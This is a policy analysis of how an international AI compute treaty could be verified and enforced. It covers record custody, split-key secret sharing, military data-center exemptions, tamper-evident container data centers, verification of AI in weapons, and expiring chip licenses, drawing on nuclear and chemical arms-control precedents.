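The simplest arrangement is for each state to keep its own records. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the inspected state stores the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, and the inspecting state can ask for a check of any record at any time.

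A state that keeps its own records can still refuse to produce one, or claim that a disk failed. The hash proves that the missing record existed but not what it contained. Honest operators lose files too, so the treaty would need to set a tolerated rate of loss. If an honest operator loses one record in 100,000, there is about a 3% chance that 3,200 random requests will include a lost one. A state that had deleted one in 1,000 would have to explain about three missing records after the same number of requests.

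States have insisted before on keeping sensitive samples and information at home. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that no sample collected in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to examine it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, warns that sovereignty and commercial concerns may limit verification before technology does.

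A national regulator could hold the records instead of the companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive anonymized usage reports, while an international agency monitors the national regimes. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer such indirect checks because they protect secrets better, and inspecting states to prefer direct checks because they are more reliable. Neither Washington nor Beijing would get much reassurance from a certificate issued by the other's regulator.

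Rivals can also exchange copies of the monitoring data. Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. Once each side has a copy, neither can withhold the record or quietly change it. A shared copy can't be taken back, so exchange suits only facts that a state can safely let its rival know permanently. Those may include chip counts, but they do not include training code.

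Under the draft treaty, states would report to an international technical body, which would have to pass all the information it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The body may ask for copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. Read literally, the draft would therefore require it to send China the weights of any American model it had copies of.

The same clause would endanger informants. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a hidden cluster to the technical body. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but it also requires the body to give China everything it receives, and doesn't say which rule takes priority. American intelligence about the cluster would reach Beijing the same way, so the CIA would probably not share it. The drafters could fix this by exempting model weights, informants and intelligence from the clause.

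Other states would be worse off. The United States and China would see everything India submitted, but India would have no matching right to see what they submitted. They could choose to show India some sensitive information if they invited it to a discussion.

### How three international bodies handle their data

The IAEA keeps most of what it learns from states confidential. Its standard agreement requires it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". It may give specific information about a country to its governing board and to staff who need it. It may not pass that information freely to other governments, which is nearly the opposite of the draft AI treaty's rule.

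Confidential information has leaked from the IAEA. Journalists often see the board's confidential reports on Iran within hours. In 2025, the agency said Iran had obtained and analyzed some of its confidential documents. Iran has accused the agency of leaking Iranian secrets to hostile governments. An AI agency would face the same accusations whether or not they were true, and an inspected state could use them as a reason to stop cooperating.

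The organization that monitors nuclear tests is much more open. Its center in Vienna collects data from about 300 stations, which detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Every member state has equal access to all the data, raw or processed, so no single state can keep the evidence from the others. The center analyzes the data but leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A small country without its own seismologists will still depend on the center's analysis.

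States can accept this openness because a seismometer reveals little about its host apart from explosions and earthquakes. A log of an AI company's training runs would reveal much more. Equal access also doesn't help if a state can switch off the sensors. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site, four Russian radiation stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Russia said sending it was voluntary. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

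The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) takes a middle course by giving members each other's declarations but classifying sensitive material and showing it only to people who need it. Under its confidentiality annex, it should ask for only the information it needs. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes between a member state and the organization over leaks.

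Five years would be long enough to protect most AI methods. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a five-year-old method will need 243 times as much compute as a new one to reach the same result. The location of a data center stays sensitive for much longer.

These rules didn't prevent a serious leak at the OPCW in 2019, when someone released an internal document that questioned the organization's findings on a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Russia used the leak to dispute those findings. An investigation concluded that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules. In 2018, the Dutch authorities also caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. As a member, Russia already received the declarations that the OPCW shares with all its members.

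*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the IAEA as its model for governing AI, with tamper-resistant reporting from chips and physical audits of data centers. The table compares this approach with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who can read the records | Who can withhold them | Precedent | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state keeps its own | That state | That state | Sensitive nuclear designs | Cankaya and colleagues, with hashes for the rival |
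| Rivals exchange copies | Both rivals | Nobody, after the exchange | START missile test data | Scher and colleagues, through a technical body |
| An international body holds them | The body and those it informs | The body | IAEA, OPCW, test-ban data center | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, on the IAEA model |
| Encrypted at home, with a split key | An agreed group of key holders | The home state, or enough key holders | None of the three bodies | Harack and colleagues, in part |

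Harack and colleagues propose locking a data center's outgoing data with one key from each side, and dividing control of chip licenses among several parties. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could set the rules for a chip. The examples below extend these ideas by using a split key for stored inspection records.

### How a split key works

Secret sharing divides a key so that an agreed number of holders can rebuild it, but a smaller group can learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, which needs only school geometry.

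Suppose the key is the number 42, and a line on a graph crosses the vertical axis at 42 with a random slope, say 17. The line's height is 59 one step to the right, 76 after two steps and 93 after three. The United States gets the first point, China the second and an international body the third.

Any two of them can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. The United States and the body, for example, know that the line rises by 34 over two steps, or 17 per step. One step back from 59 is 42. The United States alone has only one point, and lines of every slope pass through it, so the key could be anything. (Real systems use far longer numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every possible key equally likely.)

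The system can require both rivals' consent by giving the body no point. For larger groups it uses curves instead of lines, because it takes three points to fix a parabola and four to fix a cubic.

Whoever creates a key could keep a copy, so the holders should generate it jointly, by a method that never puts the whole key in one place. Each record also needs its own key. Otherwise, anyone who saw the key rebuilt to open one record could open all the others it locked.

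### Two rules for opening a record

Suppose the United States, China and the monitoring body each hold a key to the usage logs, and any two keys together open a log. If the United States suspected that a Chinese data center carried out a forbidden training run in March, it could open that center's log with the body's help, and China couldn't stop them. China could open an American log in the same way.

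But the United States and the body could also open every other Chinese log, including those unrelated to the suspected run. If China thought the body favored the United States, it would see little difference between this rule and giving the United States the key.

The body would also decide every contested case, making it the best target for spies. If one official held its share, a rival would need to recruit only that person. The body could split its share again, so that using it required any three of five officials. If each official had a 10% chance of working for a particular rival, independently of the others, that rival's chance of controlling the share would fall from 10% to under 1%. A hacker who broke into a system that all five used would defeat this protection.

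If both rivals must consent before a record is opened, neither can read the other's records against its will. But China could then refuse to open a log that showed a breach. The United States would probably treat the refusal as suspicious, but it couldn't be sure China had cheated, because a compliant state may also refuse to protect other secrets, as Iraq did in the 1990s.

Harack and colleagues point out that if a chip license needs five keys and someone destroys one, nobody can issue licenses any more. If monitoring records were protected the same way, a state could make the evidence permanently unreadable by destroying its own key.

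Adding two neutral states as key holders gives the negotiators more choices. The table shows what would happen if China refused to open one of its records. The same rules would apply if the United States refused.

| Rule | Who can open the record without China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the United States, China and the body | The United States and the body | The body decides every dispute |
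| Both rivals must consent | Nobody | Either rival can block |
| Any three of five | Any three of the other four | The body and the neutral states can open it without either rival |
| Any four of five | All four others together | China needs only one ally to block |

Requiring four of five keys to open the monitoring data seems the most acceptable rule to two governments that fear exposure more than cheating. If they fear cheating more, requiring three is better.

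All these rules treat the United States and China alike, but not other states. If only the United States, China and the body hold keys, the two rivals can open Malaysia's records and Malaysia has no say. A fairer version would split the key to each record among the state it concerns, the state that wants to see it and the body, with any two able to open it. The other two holders could then open a state's records over its objection, whether that state was Malaysia or the United States.

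A rule about keys also doesn't settle who holds the encrypted log. If the only copy is in China, China can block every rule in the table by refusing to hand it over. Keeping a copy in the body's vault would remove that veto, but a thief or a future codebreaker might then open it without anyone's permission.

### Limiting what an opened record reveals

The parties can reduce this conflict by releasing answers instead of records. The key holders would send their shares only to a protected computer, perhaps in the neutral data center described earlier. The computer would open the log, answer an agreed question, such as whether any run in March exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and delete its copy. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 125 bytes of information, far too little to reveal the weights of a large model, which fill about a terabyte.

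This makes the any-two rule much less dangerous, as long as the United States and the body can't take their shares elsewhere and use them on a copy of the log. Keeping the log in China until it goes into the protected computer is therefore safer. China could still refuse to send it, but not secretly, because the United States would hold the hash of the missing file. For usage logs, this combination looks better than either a central archive or a strict veto.

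The regime can also collect less data. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about what it is computing. At one bit per chip, a daily report on ten million chips would be 1.25 megabytes. Inspectors couldn't use such a report to tell training from ordinary service to customers, so they would still need fuller logs for some cases.

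Access logs make misuse easier to detect. The draft treaty requires them when the technical body's staff examine a company's training data. Each entry could include a hash of the one before it, and both governments could receive copies, so nobody could remove an entry unnoticed. If the United States and the body opened a Chinese record, China would find out. That notice could warn a cheater that investigators were getting close, so the parties might delay it by, say, 30 days. An access log also can't record what two key holders do in private with a stolen copy.

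Deleting data on a schedule limits how much a thief can steal at once, but it also limits investigations. If a state kept its usage logs for 90 days and an informant reported a forbidden run a year later, the evidence would be gone. Keeping the logs for two years would be more useful, though the company in the earlier example would then have to store 146 petabytes. Camera recordings could be deleted sooner unless someone had challenged them, while the chip register should be kept for as long as the treaty lasts.

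A state can't be sure that a foreign custodian has deleted every copy of the data. If the decryption key is split, the holders can make all copies unreadable by destroying enough shares of it. Under the any-two rule, two of the three holders must destroy theirs. If both rivals must consent to decryption, either rival can do this alone by destroying its share. That protects secrets well, but it also lets a guilty state destroy the evidence early. But under either rule, no holder can prove that it didn't keep a copy of its share.

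### Who would run the custodian

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. Each country could veto the body's decisions, and together they would fund its regular budget. This might keep the body neutral between Washington and Beijing, but India or Malaysia would have little reason to consider it independent.

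An agency with wider membership could also come under pressure from a powerful member. In 2002, the United States, the OPCW's largest contributor, led a successful campaign to remove the organization's head, José Bustani. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. A long fixed term and funding paid in advance would make the head of an AI agency harder to remove in this way.

Belfield suggests that the agency could grow out of the network of government institutes that test AI models. The United States formed that network mostly with allies, and without China. The agency could therefore start with American and allied staff, software and testing methods, even if its charter treated every state equally. China would have good reason to ask for a joint design from the beginning.

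Staffing would be difficult because many of the people who understand large AI clusters are American or Chinese. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and the CIA infiltrated the international inspection teams in Iraq and used them for spying. The draft treaty lets both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection approve the inspectors. This keeps out suspected spies, but it also lets a state reject the most capable people.

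A data archive could adopt Aarne and Petrie's rule for chip factories, which requires someone from each major bloc to be on site at all times. It could also use their background checks for links to intelligence agencies. If nobody could enter the server room without a colleague from a rival bloc, a spy would need an accomplice from that bloc.

The host country would have some influence as well. The IAEA and the test-ban organization are in Austria, which is neutral, while the OPCW is in the Netherlands, a member of NATO. Agreements with the host usually protect an organization's archives from searches, but the host still controls visas, electricity and the streets around the building. The choice of supplier may matter as much as the city. American law can compel American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad, so an archive in Vienna that ran on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers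 would not be fully beyond the US government's reach.

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an international institution, though they think one is most useful when three or more states have to cooperate. Two governments could exchange chip registers without one. States that do create an agency can limit how much they have to trust it. An agency that stores readable copies of every log must be neutral, competent and secure against the world's best hackers. If the agency instead holds only one of five key shares, and opening a record takes four, even a fully corrupt agency would need three governments' help to open anything.

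## Would military and intelligence data centers be covered?

A treaty could exempt every state's classified data centers and still favor the leading states, because they have the most classified computing. A state whose data centers all serve civilian customers would have nothing to exempt. A cheating government could also use the exemption to hide violations. In the earlier example, the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1.4 million. If each labeled 5% of them military, inspectors would be unable to monitor 500,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 70,000 in China.

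The MIRI draft treaty applies its training limits to governments as well as companies. Its article on training lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe, but doesn't mention military work. If the Pentagon wanted to train a 70-billion-parameter model further on 25 billion tokens of intelligence reports, the run would take just over 10²² FLOP. The draft would therefore give the technical body's staff supervised access to the reports and require Chinese inspectors to approve the run in writing. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to agree to this.

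### What is known about classified computing

The American military mostly uses the same models as everyone else. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help develop AI for national security missions, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the four companies work closely with the military, based on contracts The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

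On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. Oracle soon became the eighth. Officials gave few details about how the military would use the tools, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

Anthropic was not among them. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had been among the few available in classified settings, and that the military had used them in the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that, as of September,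 the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October and had begun to deploy versions of leading models tuned for military use. Tuning usually means further training, so classified sites may already be doing some training as well as running models.

For verification, the location of the chips matters more than the choice of supplier. TechSpot notes that the Pentagon can run these models in existing secure clouds instead of building new infrastructure. Oracle alone has ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, and supports top-secret work, according to Edwards's *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026). The companies that run America's largest commercial data centers therefore also run much of its classified computing. If military and intelligence data centers were fully exempt, Washington could expand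 the computing hidden from verification by reassigning racks that its suppliers already own.

Less is public about China. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, more than 150 times. Reuters could not confirm this, and the official had an interest in making DeepSeek look dangerous. Neither government has published the number of AI chips in its classified data centers. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist yet but might appear as governments recognized what advanced AI could do for them.

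### The case for an exemption

Governments have good reasons to keep inspectors away from these sites. An enemy that knows where a military's computers are can bomb them. Even a meter reading could be dangerous, because if American intelligence analysts used twice as much computing as usual one week, China might guess that an operation was coming.

A military that uses a lawfully trained model also breaks no rule on training, even if its queries are secret. Small sites matter less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so a classified cluster of a few hundred would fall outside its scope. Exempting such clusters is worthwhile if the alternative is no treaty.

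Nuclear safeguards also offer precedents for military exemptions. Under its additional protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, the United States can exclude activities of direct national security significance. Even states without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use such as submarine fuel, though they must tell the agency how much they have withdrawn.

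These arguments support exempting the use of models much better than they support exempting training. A secret model is also more useful to a government than to a company. Aarne and Petrie observe that a developer can't release a secretly trained model without revealing the training, which makes an expensive forbidden run a poor investment for most companies. An intelligence agency could use such a model for years without releasing it.

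### Four ways to treat classified sites

| Option | What a rival learns | What a cheat could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | Train a model of any size |
| Capped exemption | The number of exempt chips | Train as much as that number allows |
| Perimeter and chip count | Location, number and type of chips | Train on the counted chips |
| Private check of the workload | Whether the site kept the rule, and some facts about its hardware | Use undeclared chips or break the protected hardware |

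Fully exempting military and intelligence data centers would make a cap on training nearly worthless between the two leading states, because either could move a forbidden run to an exempt site. Whistleblower programs would be little help, since Harack and colleagues don't expect them to work for militaries or secret government projects.

A capped exemption lets each state keep a declared number of chips that nobody inspects. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, 3,000 exempt chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 96 days. A cap of 3,000 would thus allow nearly four forbidden runs a year. Negotiators would do better to decide how long a forbidden run should take and work backwards:

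largest safe cap = threshold in FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × time in seconds)

| Training threshold | Exempt chips that finish in 96 days | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 300 | 79 | 26 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,000 | 790 | 260 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 | 7,900 | 2,600 |

A military might need more chips than this for ordinary work. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, in its first five months (The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). The platform added ChatGPT and Grok in August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

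If each of those people used 10,000 tokens a day on a model with 500 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, they would need about 380 H100s running at training speed. Chips usually run less efficiently when answering questions than when training, so the real number might be 1,500. Analyzing drone video or running AI agents all day would take many more. A cap that military leaders would accept would therefore probably be too high for a threshold of 10²⁵, though it might be low enough for one of 10²⁶.

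The cap should be the same number of chips for each rival, not the same share of its chips. In the earlier example, one percent is 100,000 chips for the United States and 14,000 for China. The American chips could complete a 10²⁵ run in three days, and the Chinese chips would need three weeks. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger from unmonitored chips in general depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total.

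Equal numbers of exempt chips could still favor the United States, because it has more allies with advanced militaries. If Britain, Japan and the United States each had 3,000 exempt chips and combined them, they could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month. The treaty would have to ban such pooling, but the ban would be hard to check at uninspected sites. Drafters could instead give each alliance a single quota to divide among its members, though the smaller members might get little of it.

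Inspectors would also need to count the chips before the chips entered the exempt sites. The state would hand over each failed chip before adding a replacement, to prevent false reports of broken chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government might let chips "go missing" into a secret data center and blame smugglers. That excuse is believable only if some chips really do go missing, so better tracking of civilian chips would weaken it.

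Harack and colleagues suggest a temporary version, in which a state could exempt a limited number of sites or jobs at first and fewer later. They note that a rival could infer how much of a state's computing goes to military AI even from the number and size of its exemptions. A state could hide that share by always claiming its full quota.

Perimeter inspection would go further by having inspectors count the chips and check what enters and leaves, without examining what the chips compute. This would stop a classified site from growing unnoticed, but a large site could still carry out a forbidden training run without changing its chip count.

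Inspectors can do even this much only if the chips are kept away from weapons and other secret equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise. Scher and Thiergart rate a ban on AI data centers at sensitive military sites as highly feasible within one to two years. They would also keep AI chips apart from other computers that use a lot of power, because those computers make it harder to infer from a site's electricity use what its AI chips are doing.

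America's use of commercial clouds helps with the first kind of separation, since a cloud provider's data center is unlikely to contain missiles. But it may make civilian and military computing harder to tell apart. If a company has both on one campus, the treaty would need to specify which halls are exempt, and inspectors would have to monitor the cables and doors connecting those halls to the rest.

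The most complete option is to apply the confidential checks described earlier to classified sites too. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biological laboratory that must prove it isn't training a powerful AI model on dangerous data, without revealing what it is studying. A device on the lab's chips could attest to this, provided the data could not leave the building for processing elsewhere. A similar check could cover the size of training runs at a military site.

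Harack and colleagues would let a military delay the check until the information was less sensitive. Commitments made at the time would stop the military from changing the records before the check. But a state could finish a forbidden training run and use the model before anyone found out. With a six-month delay, a site with 3,000 chips would have time for nearly two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data center computing weren't yet verifiable, but could be after five years of serious effort. Military sites would probably be the last to become verifiable, since rivals would try hardest to break into them. Until then, the better compromise for a training cap is to exempt a small, fixed number of chips for using models and require all larger training runs, including the military's, to take place at sites open to checks. Those setting the cap would still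 have to assume that the exempt chips might be used for training.

### Data centers in shipping containers

A military may accept a check on its computers but refuse to reveal where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest building small data centers in standard shipping containers for such cases. Engineers from both states would examine the hardware at a shared facility and fit sensors that detect tampering. The military would then close the container and take it wherever it liked. The container would keep sending evidence about its condition and its computing through the owner's network, which would hide its location. If it lost contact for too long, the treaty could require the owner to bring it back for inspection.

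A container's size also limits the damage if someone defeats the sensors. A container with 500 H100s would take about 19 months to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run by itself. To go faster, the military would have to link several containers, and the traffic between them would have to pass through the monitored equipment.

The sensors could reveal a container's location, however. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note when each container's readings jumped. Seismic waves travel roughly six kilometers per second, so a reading accurate to one second would give the distance to within about six kilometers. Shocks from three places would locate the container. Harack and colleagues propose shielding, less precise sensors and processing the readings only in private, but they don't expect any of these to work perfectly.

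Repairs are another problem, because opening the container would break the chain of evidence. If 3% of chips failed each year, a container of 500 would lose 15. The owner could include spares or accept slower computing until the next visit to the inspection facility. A military might also refuse to commit to a record of everything its chips do, even in encrypted form. Less detailed data might be acceptable, and could still show roughly how much the chips computed.

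One version of the proposal would limit the containers to running finished models, while all major development stayed in large data centers at known locations. A state that broke out of the treaty would risk an attack on its development sites, but a surprise attack on it would probably miss some of the mobile computers its forces relied on, which would reduce the incentive to strike first. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, and nobody has shown that such a container could withstand tampering by a state.

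### Why AI in weapons is harder to check

A drone may carry only one or two AI chips, far too few to train a large model. Rules for weapons therefore usually concern what the AI may do, such as whether it can fire without a human decision. Harack and colleagues consider four ways to verify such rules and find serious problems with all of them.

Inspectors could examine a weapon to confirm that its AI has no control over the trigger, but an automated system elsewhere could still send the command to fire. The inspection could also reveal details of the weapon's design, almost any of which could help an enemy defeat it. A state could instead show that the weapon has too little computing power to act alone, but this would expose much the same secrets. Governments may never allow either method, though both are technically possible.

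The third approach is to test the AI model and then prove that the weapon contains that model and no other. But the owner could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. Preventing this would require special hardware that might take several years to develop, by a very rough estimate.

The last option is to record how the military uses the weapon and check the records later, perhaps years after a war. A computer would have to decide from the records whether an attack was lawful, which lawyers often dispute. If people decided instead, they would learn about the military's operations and equipment.

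Aarne and Petrie are similarly cautious about putting their device in weapons. A chip could not easily detect whether the drone it controls is dropping packages or bombs. In a war, the owner might also replace it with an unrestricted chip. A device that only reports could still support an agreement if each side wanted the other to keep reporting and could stop its own reporting if the other side stopped.

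Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on AI weapons can be verified only to a very limited extent today, and that five years of serious effort would improve this only somewhat. An agreement on training could exclude weapons, but its drafters would have to define a cluster carefully. If each drone had a fiftieth of an H100's computing power, a warehouse with 1,000 drones would hold 20 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft's limit is 16 in one place, so read literally, it would treat the warehouse as a data center.

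## What would hold a leading state to the rules after it signed?

If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the consequences would depend mostly on how the other responded. Each can veto action in the UN Security Council, and each matters too much to the world economy for most countries to punish it. Even if inspectors proved a breach, it could go unpunished. Some designers of agreements have therefore looked for penalties that don't need the violator's consent, such as AI chips that stop working unless other governments renew their licenses.

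### How New START came apart

The collapse of New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how little a treaty can do when a great power stops cooperating. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors given Western policy on the war in Ukraine. There had been no inspections for about three years by then, so the bigger immediate loss was the data exchange, which Russia also ended.

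The treaty provided no remedy. Its commission could decide nothing without Russia's agreement, and Russia has a veto in the Security Council. The United States could only respond by withholding its own missile data. Even so, *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reports that both governments said they were still observing the limits. They probably had good reason to keep to them, since either could have added warheads if the other had done so, and satellites could still count missile silos.

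The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer and called for a new treaty that included China, which refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

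An AI cap would probably not last three years without inspections, because satellites can't show what a data center is computing.

Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Russia secretly deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and later the nuclear deal with Iran, although Russia and Iran were complying. Perkovich writes that many foreign observers conclude that the United States believes its power lets it leave agreements without severe consequences. He also suggests that cheating may be less risky for governments without opposition parties or a free press.

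This matters for equal treatment. A treaty that punished secret breaches but made withdrawal easy would probably constrain China more than the United States.

### Who would decide that a state had broken the rules

The simplest body to judge violations is a commission of the two rivals, like the one under New START. It can clear up misunderstandings, but neither side will vote to condemn itself. The nearest thing Washington and Beijing have planned for AI is a channel for reporting incidents, which would pass on information but not judge either side. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

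MIRI's draft treaty has a fuller procedure. A state that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't settle the complaint, it can go to the Executive Council of the United States and China. The council can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

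The council needs consensus to act, and the draft does not require an accused member to step aside. Suppose Chinese analysts discover an undeclared cluster in Texas. The United States could block any finding against itself. If the cluster were in India, the United States and China could find India in breach and order it to hand over the chips, and India would have no vote.

The two council members can also amend the treaty for everyone. Other states may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt anything they propose. Scher and colleagues defend this structure as reflecting who has power over AI, and they expect that other influential states might join the council. But adding members would give more states a veto, which would make it harder to reach a finding against any of them.

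In a council of two, barring the accused from voting would leave its rival as the only judge. The rule could work in a larger council. If the council had nine members and a finding needed six of the eight votes left after excluding the accused, China would need the support of three other members to block a finding against it. The IAEA's board works somewhat like this. It reported Iran to the Security Council by majority vote in 2006. Washington and Beijing might accept such a vote more easily if the council could only publish its finding, leaving each government to choose its own response.

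The Security Council is a poor judge of a leading state because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions or force, including against themselves. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The Council has acted against other states. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 after a nuclear test, even though North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has sanctioned Iran several times. Sending AI violations to the Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for serious chemical ones, would therefore threaten India or Malaysia but not the five permanent members.

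An international court seems no more promising. In their November declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin called the consent of states fundamentally important and said the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their powers, according to the text published in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026). The passage concerns the prosecution of officials, not AI, but it suggests that none of the three governments wants outsiders to judge it.

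### Licenses that expire

Hardware could impose consequences on a state that broke the rules, without needing a vote. FlexHEG, the sealed device that could sit in every AI chip, could let the chip run only while it had valid rules and a current license. Aarne and Petrie explain how this might work and how governments might abuse it.

In the basic version of the scheme, a small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, must all sign any change to the rules. Chips lock when their current rules expire, so if extending the rules also required every signature, one approver could shut down every chip in the world by refusing to sign. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can therefore extend the existing rules.

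The number of signatures needed for an extension affects how states could abuse the process. If one is enough, a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule, then secretly extend the old one in some of its own data centers. If two of three approvers must sign, two of them could threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third gave way. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers every signature, so that nobody could sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

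Drafters could also let states vote on the rules. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with four votes can block it. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, but the other seven votes would then be enough to pass the change.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto. If a major state had no veto, the others could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by that state.

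A license for an individual chip is more precise, because the signers can target one state. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union sign the licenses, and each always signs for its own chips unless it agrees to a shutdown.

| Signatures needed to renew | Who could stop American chips | Who could stop Chinese chips | Who could stop Malaysian chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Nobody without American agreement | Nobody without Chinese agreement | All three together |
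| Any two | China and the EU together | The United States and the EU together | Any two |
| All three | China or the EU alone | The United States or the EU alone | Any one |

The first rule protects against abuse, as Aarne and Petrie mention, but it also exempts the signers, so the switch works only against everyone else. The third rule exposes the United States and China equally, but it would let China stop American chips during a crisis over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI. The second rule is the best of the three if both countries trust the third signer. China would probably object to the European Union in that role, since most EU members are American allies.

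Expiry is also slow. If licenses last 90 days and a state starts cheating just after a renewal, a site with 20,000 H100s could complete six training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP before its chips stopped. Weekly licenses would stop the site partway through its first run, which takes about two weeks, but they would also let a network failure or a delayed signature shut down lawful work within days.

A fallback set of rules would make expiry less drastic. A chip whose license had run out could still run any workload in a small cluster, and perhaps keep running models that the approvers had already judged safe. Hospitals and banks could keep using AI while large training runs stopped. Governments might be more willing to let licenses expire if doing so caused less damage. Aarne and Petrie expect fallback rules to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that a major state would accept being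 shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

Another option is a ratchet, under which new rules can only be looser than old ones. This would protect chip owners from harsher rules later, but it would also stop the parties from lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve. A ban on future rules that unfairly favor particular states would be more useful, but nobody knows how to express it precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

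### Who would fear the switch

The United States has the most to lose from a switch that can turn off AI chips, because it has most of the world's AI computing power. China has already accused Nvidia of hiding remote controls in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Military planners in both countries would worry that an enemy could let the chips' licenses lapse at the start of a war. Companies that rent out chips would have to warn customers that a diplomatic quarrel could interrupt their service.

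States that import all their AI chips have a different worry, because under the rules in the table they would have no signature to withhold. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, but India would then only share a veto with other states.

The most dangerous case is a one-sided failure. Suppose China found a flaw that freed its own chips from the rules. If renewing a license required all three signatures, China could then refuse to renew American licenses and become the only state able to train large models. The United States could do the same to China if it found the flaw. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a failure could make automatic enforcement unacceptable to many important states.

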